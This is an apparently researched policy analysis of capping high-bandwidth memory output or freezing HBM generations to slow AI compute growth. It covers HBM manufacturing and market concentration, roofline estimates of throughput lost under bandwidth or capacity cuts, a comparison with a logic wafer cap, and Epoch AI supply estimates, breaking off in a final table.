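# Capping high-bandwidth memory output and stacking advances to slow the growth of AI compute

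## What high-bandwidth memory is and what a cap on it would limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made by stacking several thin memory dies (a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry), connecting them vertically and mounting the stack right beside a processor. The dies are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The stack has a very wide data connection, so the processor can read far more bytes per second from it than from memory modules elsewhere on a circuit board. The American chip designer AMD began the work that led to HBM in the 2000s, and its South Korean partner SK Hynix made the first HBM chip in December 2013. HBM first went on sale in 2015, in an AMD graphics chip meant mainly for video games. Nvidia's Tesla P100 brought HBM to data centres the following year. By early 2026, every major maker of AI chips used it, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth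 Memory* (2026).

Limiting processors is the obvious way to slow the growth of AI computing power. Limiting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another option, since nearly all leading AI processors depend on it and three companies make nearly all of it. The main questions are whether a limit on memory would slow the growth of usable AI compute, and whether it would harm everyone else less than a limit on processors.

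A cap on HBM might do less harm outside AI than a cap on advanced processors. HBM is expensive to make, and James (2025), in *JEDEC Officially Releases HBM4 Memory Standard*, thinks the expense may confine the newest generation to AI, scientific computing and graphics. The most advanced processor plants also supply phones and laptops. However, HBM comes out of the same plants as the memory in those phones and laptops, so a limit on HBM would change the supply of ordinary memory too.

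### The parts of an accelerator

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a package containing several pieces of silicon. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic. The HBM stacks beside them hold the model's parameters and intermediate results, and they limit the speed of much of the work of running a language model. The dies and stacks sit on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon or organic material that carries the wiring between them. Joining them this way is called advanced packaging, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, calls its process CoWoS. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has places for six stacks and uses five, which give it 80 GB of memory and about 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth.

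The interposer is there because of the number of wires. Up to the generation known as HBM3E, each stack has 1,024 data lines, and power and control need more wiring on top. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, point out that neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can carry so many lines in so little space. The same width explains the speed. One line of an HBM3 stack runs at 6.4 gigabits per second (Gb/s), which is no faster than a line of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers. But a DDR5 module has 64 data lines:

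- HBM3 stack: 1,024 lines × 6.4 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 819 GB/s
- DDR5 module: 64 lines × 6.4 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 51 GB/s

A server processor with a dozen such modules would still have less memory bandwidth than a single stack provides. The interposer may become less essential. In July 2026 JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published a variant that keeps the HBM4 stack but narrows its external connection to 512 faster lines, so it can sit on an ordinary organic substrate.

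Long wires use more energy, add delay and degrade the signal at these speeds, so the stack has to sit directly against the edge of the logic die, which engineers call the shoreline. Patel and colleagues explain that memory can occupy only two of the four edges, because the other two carry the links to the rest of the system. Makers therefore have to build upwards to get enough capacity, and a designer who can only buy poorer stacks cannot compensate by surrounding the processor with more of them.

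That leaves a designer three ways to give an accelerator more memory: add stacks where the edge has room, order stacks with more layers, or move to a faster and denser generation. Nvidia has used all three. Its A100 carried 80 GB, and in August 2025 Patel and colleagues described an Nvidia roadmap that reached 1,024 GB with a future product, Rubin Ultra.

### How manufacturers make it

An HBM stack begins as DRAM wafers, made in the same plants as DDR5 and largely on the same machines, but the dies are laid out differently from the start. Every die except the top one needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical electrical connections that carry power and data to the dies above, and these take up area. Patel and colleagues report that an SK Hynix DDR4 die (the generation before DDR5) holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and an SK Hynix HBM3 die holds 0.16, so the DDR4 die fits 85% more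 memory into the same area.

To form the vias, etching machines cut narrow holes partway through the wafer, and deposition and plating machines fill them with metal. The maker then bonds the wafer to a temporary carrier for support and grinds and etches its back to expose the ends of the vias. Grinding also makes the dies thin enough for twelve to fit in a stack less than a millimetre tall. SK Hynix's HBM3 dies were 30 micrometres thick, and silicon that thin warps and breaks easily. The wafer also needs bumps, the tiny metal contacts that join one die to the next. HBM wafers have bumps on both sides, except wafers for the top die, which have them on only one side and have no vias.

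These are the steps that a DDR5 line lacks. Patel and colleagues report that the tools for making vias are the main bottleneck when a company converts DDR5 capacity to HBM, which is why the industry now states HBM capacity as TSV capacity. This would help anyone who wanted to limit output, because counting a plant's TSV tools would give a much better estimate of how much HBM it can make than counting its DRAM wafers.

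The maker then cuts the wafers into dies and stacks them on a base die, a logic chip that connects the stack to the processor. SK Hynix places the dies, melts all the joints at once and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound (MR-MUF). Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and bond each layer separately under heat and pressure (TC-NCF). Patel and colleagues judge SK Hynix's method more productive and better at shedding heat.

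With either method, errors compound. If each bond succeeds with probability *y* and a stack needs *n* bonds, the share of good stacks is *y* to the power *n*. At 99% per bond, 92% of 8-high stacks, 89% of 12-high stacks and 85% of 16-high stacks are good. Patel and colleagues, who give this rule, print 87% for 12-high stacks. Real stacks do worse because a slight tilt, harmless in one layer, can add up to a fault several layers higher. But Patel and colleagues think the greater losses come earlier, in the DRAM wafers. The vias have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack, especially when the dies refresh their contents, and a weak power network ruins otherwise sound memory. In HBM3E, SK Hynix addressed this by placing power vias all around the die, which raised their number almost sixfold.

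Makers test the dies before stacking, since one bad die can spoil the whole stack, and they test the finished stack again. The customer then runs its own tests, called qualification, which can delay a product for months. According to the market researcher TrendForce, cited in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, SK Hynix had trouble with the data signals in its HBM4, qualification slipped, and volume production moved to the third quarter of 2026. In the meantime, SK Hynix switched some of its capacity to DDR5 and low-power memory. This is an outside analyst's account and covers only part of one company's capacity, but it suggests that a maker would switch wafers to other kinds of memory if a cap kept them out of HBM.

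Finally, a packaging plant, usually TSMC's, mounts the memory stacks and logic dies side by side on the interposer. Until then, the memory and the processor are separate products, most often made by different companies. According to AI Frontiers, this separation let the United States restrict HBM on its own. A cap on HBM output would also depend on it.

### The generations so far

JEDEC numbers the generations of HBM, and an E after the number marks a faster extension of that generation. The table describes stacks that makers have sold or announced, which often differ from what the standards allow. The HBM3E figures come from Siemens (2026), a supplier of chip-design software. The HBM4 figures come from Samsung (2026), which announced the start of mass production in February, and the HBM4E figures come from a second Samsung (2026) announcement, in May, of the first samples.

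| Generation | Mass production from | DRAM layers | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Early product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 4 or 8 | up to 8 GB | 256 GB/s | Nvidia Tesla P100 |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 8 | 16 GB | 410–460 GB/s | Nvidia A100 (80 GB version) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 8 or 12 | 16–24 GB | 819 GB/s | Nvidia H100 |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 8 or 12 | 24–36 GB | over 1.2 TB/s | Nvidia H200 |
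| HBM4 | 2026 | 12 (16 planned) | 24–36 GB (48 GB planned) | up to 3.3 TB/s | Nvidia Vera Rubin, AMD Instinct MI455X |
| HBM4E | samples in May 2026 | 12 (8 and 16 planned) | 48 GB (32 and 64 GB planned) | up to 3.6 TB/s | Nvidia Rubin Ultra (planned) |

A package with eight typical HBM3 stacks of 16 GB each has 128 GB of memory and roughly 6.6 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*.

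Capacity per stack grew sixfold between HBM2 and the HBM4E samples, from 8 GB to 48 GB. Taller stacks account for little of that growth, since the number of layers rose only from eight to twelve, while the capacity of each die quadrupled from 1 GB to 4 GB. Bandwidth grew fourteenfold, and none of that came from added layers. The connection doubled in width, from 1,024 to 2,048 lines, and each line became seven times as fast, from 2 to 14 Gb/s. A rule that limited only the height of stacks would not have prevented most of this progress.

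Memory sold under the same generation name can also differ in speed. JEDEC's HBM4 standard, published in April 2025, specifies 8 Gb/s per line and 2 TB/s per stack. Samsung's HBM4 runs at a steady 11.7 Gb/s per line, or about 3 TB/s per stack, and reaches the advertised 3.3 TB/s only at its top speed of 13 Gb/s.

HBM4 is still new, and most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from HBM3E. Demand for HBM4 was expected to grow from the third quarter, as the Nvidia and AMD accelerators in the table began to ship, according to 李 in *三星2026年Q2夺回DRAM全球第一，市占39%重登王座*.

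### Who makes it, and who decides

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18% (the figures are rounded). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have taken the lead for the first time in the current boom. 권 reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein inferred these figures from South Korean export statistics by province, which it could do because production is concentrated in so few places. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong, and SK Hynix produces in North Chungcheong and in Gyeonggi, where its Icheon plant is. Micron is based in Boise, Idaho, and makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan.

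The three firms account for 97% of HBM production measured by wafers, according to AI Frontiers. Ordinary DRAM is somewhat less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, the same three firms had 88% of DRAM revenue and the Chinese company CXMT had 9%, according to Counterpoint figures cited in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. CXMT also makes HBM, but AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that it was producing HBM2 and working on HBM3, three to four years behind the leaders.

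New producers could not quickly replace the output lost to a cap. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start up, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* projects that even the plants planned by the market leader, SK Hynix, in the United States and South Korea will not ease the memory shortage before late 2027.

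Some of the machines have even fewer suppliers. Until the autumn of 2024, SK Hynix bought all its bonding machines for HBM from one South Korean firm, Hanmi. After SK Hynix placed a large order with a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's plants in April 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that within months, if not weeks, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products without them. SK Hynix gave Hanmi a small new order, and the engineers came back.

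TSMC and Nvidia, neither of which is a memory maker, strongly influence how much HBM reaches users. TSMC makes the logic dies for most accelerators, runs the packaging lines where the stacks are attached, and supplies base dies to memory makers, although Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre process. Nvidia is the largest HBM customer. Patel and colleagues expected it to still account for most HBM demand in 2027, although Google, Amazon and others are ordering more for their own chips. Nvidia uses tests to choose which makers' stacks go into its products. The Nation Thailand's *Samsung wins ‘world’s first’ battle in HBM4 race* (2026) reported in February 2026 that Samsung's HBM4 had apparently passed them. Nvidia's production schedule matters as much as its tests, because a change in the schedule for its Rubin accelerators alters how much HBM4 the memory makers can sell.

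### Three possible limits

A *volume cap* would limit the quantity of HBM that makers produce in a year. Regulators could count bits, stacks or total bandwidth. Under a cap of 36 million GB a year, for example, makers could produce a million 12-high stacks of HBM3E or a million of Samsung's 12-high HBM4 stacks, because both hold 36 GB. The HBM3E stacks would supply about 1.2 million TB/s of bandwidth in total, and the HBM4 stacks up to 3.3 million TB/s. A cap on bits would therefore push makers towards faster stacks, and a cap on stacks would push them towards stacks that are both faster and taller. A cap on bandwidth would do neither, but it would not limit capacity.

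Users would adapt to a volume cap too. Patel and colleagues observe that developers enlarge their models to fill whatever HBM they can get, and drop memory-saving measures, such as storing parameters at lower precision, when memory is plentiful. If HBM became scarce, developers would presumably resume these measures, and useful work would then fall by less than the memory supply.

A *generation freeze* would ban HBM beyond a stated standard, layer count, speed or bonding method. For example, it could ban hybrid bonding, which removes the bumps and so leaves room for more dies. Under a freeze at HBM3E, an accelerator with eight 12-high stacks would have 288 GB of memory and about 10 TB/s of bandwidth; eight of Samsung's HBM4 stacks could give the same package up to 26 TB/s. The freeze would not limit quantity, so companies could still buy as many of the slower accelerators as the plants could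 make. A freeze "at HBM4" that named no speed might restrain very little, because Samsung's HBM4 far exceeds the speed in the HBM4 standard.

A *logic wafer cap* would limit the number of silicon discs that chipmakers use to produce processor dies with the most advanced processes. The two memory policies have to be cheaper than this alternative to be worth choosing. If the cap covered all such wafers, part of the cost would fall on phones and laptops. If it covered only wafers for accelerators, inspectors would need to know what each wafer was for. Memory and logic are also harder to separate than they used to be. Samsung makes its base dies with a process of the same class as the one used for Nvidia's H100, so a broad cap on advanced logic would also restrict HBM unless it exempted base dies.

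No government has adopted a volume cap or a generation freeze to slow AI. The nearest precedent is the US export controls of December 2024, which restricted HBM sales to China in order to slow Chinese production of AI chips. Those controls limit where advanced HBM may go, but SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron may still make as much of it as they can sell elsewhere.

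## Calculations: how memory supply limits usable compute

An accelerator's advertised speed is the rate its arithmetic units could reach if data always arrived in time. In practice, the units are often idle because data arrives from memory too slowly. The amount a limit on HBM would slow a task depends mainly on the task's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of calculations it performs for each byte it reads.

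### The roofline model

The standard way to estimate the effect is the roofline model:

usable rate = the lesser of (peak rate) and (arithmetic intensity × bandwidth)

On a graph, the usable rate rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak rate, then stays flat. It levels off at the break-even point, which equals the peak rate divided by bandwidth. Tasks below that point are memory-bound and would not benefit from faster arithmetic, while tasks above it are compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

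One example is the R200, the accelerator in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) gives its peak rate as 33.3 PFLOP/s (33.3 million billion operations per second) for numbers stored in 4 bits (FP4), and its memory bandwidth as 20.5 TB/s. Dividing the peak rate by the bandwidth gives a break-even point of about 1,620 operations per byte. The table applies the formula to the R200 for tasks of different intensity, and then to an R200 with half the bandwidth or half the peak rate.

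| Operations per byte | R200 (PFLOP/s) | Half the bandwidth | Half the peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 250 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| 5,000 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

The published bandwidth of this product has changed a lot. Nvidia first announced 13 TB/s, and the figure rose to 20.5 TB/s when it asked for faster HBM4. At the launch in January 2026 the figure was 22 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB/s and 35 PFLOP/s, which moves the break-even point to about 1,820. For a memory-bound task, going from 13 to 22 TB/s gives 69% more usable compute from much the same logic silicon.

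The break-even point also depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, the same chip peaks at only 4 PFLOP/s and breaks even at about 208 operations per byte. But 16-bit numbers take up four times as much memory as 4-bit ones, so a task also performs fewer operations per byte.

Chips' arithmetic rates have grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the break-even point rose between the A100 and the H100. A freeze on HBM generations would raise the break-even point further if logic kept improving.

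### Reading prompts and pretraining

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip uses each of the model's parameters (also called weights) in one multiplication and one addition. An FP4 parameter occupies half a byte, so processing a single token takes about 4 operations per byte read from memory. If the chip processes many tokens together, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so the operations per byte rise in proportion to the number of tokens.

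This happens in prefill, the phase in which a chip processes a user's prompt. The R200 needs about 400 tokens to reach the break-even point. With half the bandwidth it would need about 800, which is still only a short document. The threshold is higher for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert processes one token in 32 on average, so the chip needs about 13,000 tokens at once. A busy server can combine several prompts to reach that number.

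Real prefill also includes smaller operations that are memory-bound, so slower memory does slow it somewhat. In *SPAD*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025) simulated a machine with eight H100s processing two 1,024-token prompts with BLOOM-176B, a 176-billion-parameter model. Cutting bandwidth by about 25% made prefill take 8% longer, and cutting it by 40% made it take 17% longer. Both results fit a model in which about a quarter of the original prefill time is inversely proportional to bandwidth. If so, halving the bandwidth would make prefill take about 25% longer and reduce throughput by 20%.

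Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It resembles prefill but has far more tokens in each batch, so it should be even less sensitive to bandwidth. Nvidia's engineers found a sign of this in 2024, when they made a pretraining benchmark on 512 H100s run 4% faster by shifting power within each chip from cache memory to the arithmetic units. The shift would have helped little if the arithmetic units had mostly been waiting for data from HBM.

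The H200 offers a rougher test because it combines the H100's processor with both more bandwidth (1.4 times as much) and more memory (nearly 1.8 times). In the same round of benchmarks, it was only 14% faster than the H100 at fine-tuning, or further training, a finished 70-billion-parameter language model. If the extra bandwidth explained the whole gain, halving the H100's bandwidth would cut its speed on this task by about 29%. The true loss is probably smaller, since the larger memory may have helped too. The H200's advantage was larger, at 47%, in training graph neural networks, which analyse data such as molecules or webs of transactions.

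### Generating tokens

After prefill, the model writes its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Each token depends on the one before, so a chip serving a single user has to read all the parameters it uses from memory for every token. At 4 operations per byte, an R200 would reach 0.08 PFLOP/s, or a quarter of one percent of its peak.

Operators therefore serve many users at once. With a batch of 64 users, each parameter read serves 64 tokens, and the usable rate could rise to about 5 PFLOP/s. Reaching the break-even point would take a batch of about 400. However, batching reduces only the parameter reads needed per token. For each user, the chip also stores a key-value cache (KV cache) of intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation, so it doesn't have to compute them again. It has to read the whole cache for each new token, and one user's cache is of no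 use to another. As *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, this part of decode stays memory-bound at any batch size and grows with the length of the text.

*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) measured how batch size affects output on an H100. For a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, raising the batch from 1 to 256 increased output only 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. Memory bandwidth was still the limit at large batch sizes, where many engineers had assumed that decode becomes compute-bound. During the attention step, which reads the KV cache, the chip spent over half of its cycles waiting for data.

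So halving the bandwidth should halve decode throughput. This is an upper estimate of the loss, because some decode time is spent on neither memory access nor arithmetic. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) compares roofline predictions with measured times on H100s and reports errors of 35–47% for decode. At small batch sizes, much of the time is fixed overhead from starting each operation and coordinating with the host computer. If this overhead takes up 40% of decode time, halving the bandwidth would cut throughput by about 38%.

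Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT* reports that the H200 scored about 45% higher than the H100 when both ran a 70-billion-parameter model. This is close to the H200's advantage in bandwidth, as the theory predicts, but bandwidth may not explain the whole gain. Nvidia had also raised the H200's power limit to 1,000 watts for this result, and the chip's larger memory meant that Nvidia no longer had to split the model between chips.

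According to Ma and Patterson, long contexts, reasoning models, mixture-of-experts models and models that handle images or video all strain both memory bandwidth and memory capacity. The one exception among the main trends in language models is diffusion, which drafts all the tokens together and then refines them, and mainly needs more arithmetic. A memory cap would give developers a reason to work more on diffusion models for text.

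### Halving capacity

Shorter stacks would reduce memory capacity but not bandwidth, while fewer stacks per chip would reduce both.

For decode, the chip's memory has to hold the model's parameters and the KV caches of all the users in the batch. The size of one cache follows from the design of the model:

KV cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 accounts for the chip storing both a key and a value. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 KV heads of size 128, so with 16-bit numbers it needs about 131,000 bytes per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens fills about 17 GB, more than the 16 GB the model itself takes up. *RetroInfer* (2025) reports that an 80 GB A100 can serve four such conversations at once. With 40 GB it could serve only one, and output would fall by about 36% because the chip would read the model's parameters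 for one user instead of sharing that read among four. For long texts, then, halving the capacity reduces output less than halving the bandwidth would.

Losing memory reduces output much more when the model nearly fills the chip. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives the example of an 80 GB chip on which the model takes 64 GB. Each user with 8,000 tokens of context needs 2 GB, so the remaining 16 GB holds eight users. If the chip had 72 GB, 10% less, it could hold four users. It would then read 72 GB per step to produce four tokens, instead of 80 GB to produce eight, and its output would fall by 44%. With 40 GB, it could not hold the model.

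The operator can then split the model across several chips. Suppose *N* chips share one copy of a model of size *W*. Each chip has memory *C* and bandwidth *B*, and each user's cache takes up *k*. If the operator fills the memory with users, every chip reads its whole memory once per step, so:

tokens per second per chip = (*B* ÷ *k*) × (1 − *W* ÷ (*N* × *C*))

The table uses the sizes from FlashAccel's example and the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. It ignores the time that chips spend communicating.

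| Chips sharing one copy | Tokens/s per chip, 80 GB each | Tokens/s per chip, 40 GB each | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 335 | model does not fit | total |
| 2 | 1,005 | 335 | 67% |
| 4 | 1,340 | 1,005 | 25% |
| 8 | 1,508 | 1,340 | 11% |

An operator with two chips would lose two thirds of its output, and one with eight would lose about a ninth. A limit on capacity would therefore hurt small operators most, while the largest AI companies, which already link dozens of chips, could avoid much of its effect.

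*FLINT* (2026) finds that spreading a model over more chips just to get enough memory adds communication and synchronisation delays. The worst delays occur in mixture-of-experts models, where chips that receive fewer tokens have to wait for those that receive more. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculates that chips have to synchronise within about a millionth of a second, or the delays waste the memory bandwidth that the extra chips add.

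A shortage of memory capacity also makes chips do more computation. When a user sends a second message, the server can reuse the KV cache from the first, but only if that cache is still in memory. Otherwise the chip has to process the whole conversation again. FlashAccel cites an estimate that keeping enough old caches for efficient reuse can take up to four times as much memory.

Small models with short contexts would hardly be affected. Recasens and colleagues found that a model with 1.3 billion parameters came close to its maximum throughput using only 40% of the available cache memory.

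In pretraining, memory capacity mostly determines how many chips a developer needs to start a run. NVIDIA's *Peak Training* reports that a benchmark based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 ran on 64 Blackwell chips, while the previous generation, which had less memory, needed 256. This difference matters little to a company with 20,000 or more chips in a cluster. Developers can also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. At most, this repeats the whole forward pass, which is about a third of the arithmetic in a training step, so throughput would fall by about 25%.

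### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers, known as the rollout, is decode, the workload that depends most on memory, while adjusting the parameters is training, which depends on memory much less.

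The rollout takes up most of each training step. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), Iso, Mitra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using 32 Nvidia GB200 accelerators. The rollout took 133.6 of the 185.3 seconds per step in one setting, and 100.0 of 151.2 in another. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar share for mathematics, 66–73%, and 56% for an office task in which the model also had to use software tools.

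If halving the bandwidth doubled the rollout time, Iso and colleagues' first step would take 318.9 seconds and the second 251.2, so training would be 40–42% slower. If part of the rollout time does not depend on bandwidth, as in the H100 measurements, the slowdown would be nearer 30%.

The problem remains when the two stages run side by side. Iso and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which 12 machines generated answers while 4 trained the model, which hid most of the rollout time. With half the bandwidth, the developer would need about 24 machines to generate answers for the same 4, so it would take about 28 machines to do the work of 16.

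Batches also shrink as a rollout goes on, because some answers are much longer than others. In one run in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. For most of that time, the chips were reading all the model's parameters to generate the last few answers.

Memory capacity is tight as well. During training, the chips have to hold the model, the gradients, the optimiser's records and the KV caches, and *NgramRL* (2026) describes accelerator memory as already full. Less memory would force smaller batches. In tests at Tencent, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that quadrupling the batch increased the time to generate it only from 39 to 68 seconds, so throughput rose 2.29-fold. A developer forced to return to the original batch size would lose 56% of its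 generation speed. In a second workload, though, quadrupling the batch increased throughput by only 36%.

Speculative decoding is a partial remedy. A small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, which uses spare arithmetic capacity to reduce memory reads. In tests by Iso and colleagues, it cut rollout time from 133.6 to 87.0 seconds. But the gain depends on good drafts of the right length. When they raised the draft length from three tokens to five in the same setting, generation became slower than with no drafting. The draft model also takes up memory.

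### How a logic cap would differ

A logic cap would work in the opposite direction, at least once designers had adjusted their chips to it. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) came close to simulating one in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*. They lowered an H200's processor clock from 1,980 to 780 MHz and left the memory at full speed. Decode throughput for answers of about 1,000 tokens fell by roughly 1% or less in nearly every case, though prefill slowed down. Their models were small, with about 4 billion parameters, and their software left the chip idle more than half the time, giving it spare capacity that a well-run service would not have. With answers of 16,000 tokens and large batches, models with standard attention needed at least 1,590 MHz to stay within 5% of full speed.

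Zhang and colleagues' simulation used a much larger model. Decode took 22% longer when they halved the H100's arithmetic capacity, but only about 2% longer when they removed nearly a fifth of its cores.

The next table compares the two kinds of cut. The bandwidth column repeats the estimates above. In the last column, prefill, pretraining and the training part of reinforcement learning slow down in proportion to the cut in arithmetic, except for the time they spend on memory. Decode slows by between zero and Zhang and colleagues' figure of 22%.

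| Workload | Throughput lost with half the bandwidth | Throughput lost with half the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0–29% | 37–50% |
| Prefill | about 20% | about 43% |
| Decode | 38–50% | 0–18% |
| Reinforcement learning | 28–42% | 21–32% |

A memory cap would slow decode, and therefore everyday use of AI models, the most. It would slow reinforcement learning less and pretraining least. This order could be a drawback for a policy meant to slow the development of more capable systems, since development starts with pretraining. However, reinforcement learning now drives much of the improvement in reasoning models, and the two caps differ least for that workload.

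These figures apply to chips with less memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. A generation freeze would lead directly to such chips, but a volume cap would do so only if designers put less memory on each chip. If every accelerator kept its usual stacks, halving the HBM supply would halve the number of accelerators, and pretraining capacity would fall as much as decode capacity. A logic cap would have the same effect at first, because the edges of the logic dies are already full and couldn't connect to the spare HBM. The two caps would differ more after a few years, once designers could build chips around whichever component was plentiful. Under a memory cap, for example, they could use low-bandwidth chips for prefill.

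### From one chip to the world's supply

The total memory bandwidth of the world's accelerators gives an idea of how fast a cap would take effect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has been growing 4.1-fold a year. Epoch treats the total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models, because bandwidth often limits decode.

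If the total grew 4.1-fold to reach 70 million TB/s, it stood at about 17 million a year earlier, and the chips shipped during that year added about 53 million. Suppose a cap then held shipments at 53 million TB/s a year:

| | Total with flat shipments (million TB/s) | Total on the 4.1-fold trend (million TB/s) | Capped total as a share of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| After one year | 123 | 287 | 43% |
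| After two years | 176 | 1,180 | 15% |

The stock would keep growing under the cap, by 76% in the first year and 43% in the second. But its growth would be linear instead of exponential, so the gap between the capped and uncapped stock would widen quickly.

The example assumes that the trend would have continued without the cap. This is a strong assumption, because annual shipments would have to rise from 53 million TB/s to 217 million in the first year and about 890 million in the second. Memory makers might not manage that, and if they can't, the cap would restrain compute less than the table suggests.

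It also assumes that nobody retires any chips. If accelerators lasted four years, the capped total would stop growing at about 212 million TB/s, when each year's new chips only replaced retired ones.

The starting figures are reasonably firm. Epoch AI multiplied estimated shipments of each chip by its bandwidth. When it varied its assumptions about which versions of the chips had sold, the total ranged from 68 to 75 million TB/s and growth from 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Growth at the top of that range would change the capped total after two years by only about 3 million TB/s, but it would raise the uncapped total to about 1,420 million. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei but leaves out smaller makers. It counts chips when they ship, although some take months to enter service or never do.

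These totals assume a cap on bandwidth, and a cap on gigabytes would restrain growth less. Nvidia's GB300 and its successor, Rubin, both have 288 GB of HBM, but the GB300 has 8 TB/s of bandwidth and Rubin has 19.2 TB/s. If last year's chips had all been like the GB300 and this year's were all like Rubin, a cap that held gigabytes flat would still let annual shipments of bandwidth rise from 53 million to about 127 million TB/s. The total after one year would be 197 million TB/s instead of 123 million.

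On the same trend, a government that waited a year and then froze shipments at the latest annual level would freeze them at 217 million TB/s, four times the level a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, AI chips used over 90% of the HBM made in 2025, so chip companies could not make up much of the shortfall by taking memory from other customers.

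## Supply and cost estimates: a memory cap compared with a logic wafer cap

The main reason to prefer a memory cap to a cap on all advanced logic wafers is that it should cost industries outside AI less. The difference depends on AI's share of each component, who would get the wafers that a cap still allowed, and what memory makers would do with the production lines they could no longer use for HBM.

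### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

Companies don't publish how many wafers or memory stacks their AI chips use, so Epoch AI works it out from sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. Epoch first estimates how many chips of each type they sold in each quarter, largely from revenue. It then multiplies those numbers by each chip's bill of materials, the list of parts that go into one chip, and allows for parts lost to defects:

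- Logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of good dies × share of good packages)
- HBM spending = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ share of good packages

Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM. If HBM cost $12 per GB and 95% of packages worked, making a million usable B300s would take about $3.6 billion of HBM.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's logic wafers 10 weeks before the chip is sold, and that the HBM enters packaging 8 weeks before the sale. It also counts chips that used parts but never appeared in sales, such as the 600,000–700,000 H20s that Nvidia could not sell after the US tightened its export rules in April 2025.

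Epoch then estimates the world's total supply. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by a typical wafer price, about $20,000 for the 3-nanometre (3 nm) process and $17,500 for 5 nm, and adds roughly a tenth for other manufacturers. This gives 3.8 million wafers in 2025. For HBM, it uses Micron's estimate of $35 billion for the whole market in 2025, and for packaging it uses analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity. Since most of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch gives each one a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. It reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

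| Component | Four designers' share of world supply, 2025 | Nvidia alone | Four designers' spending, 2025 | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Share of component cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 90% | 69% | $31.5 billion | 52% | 63% |
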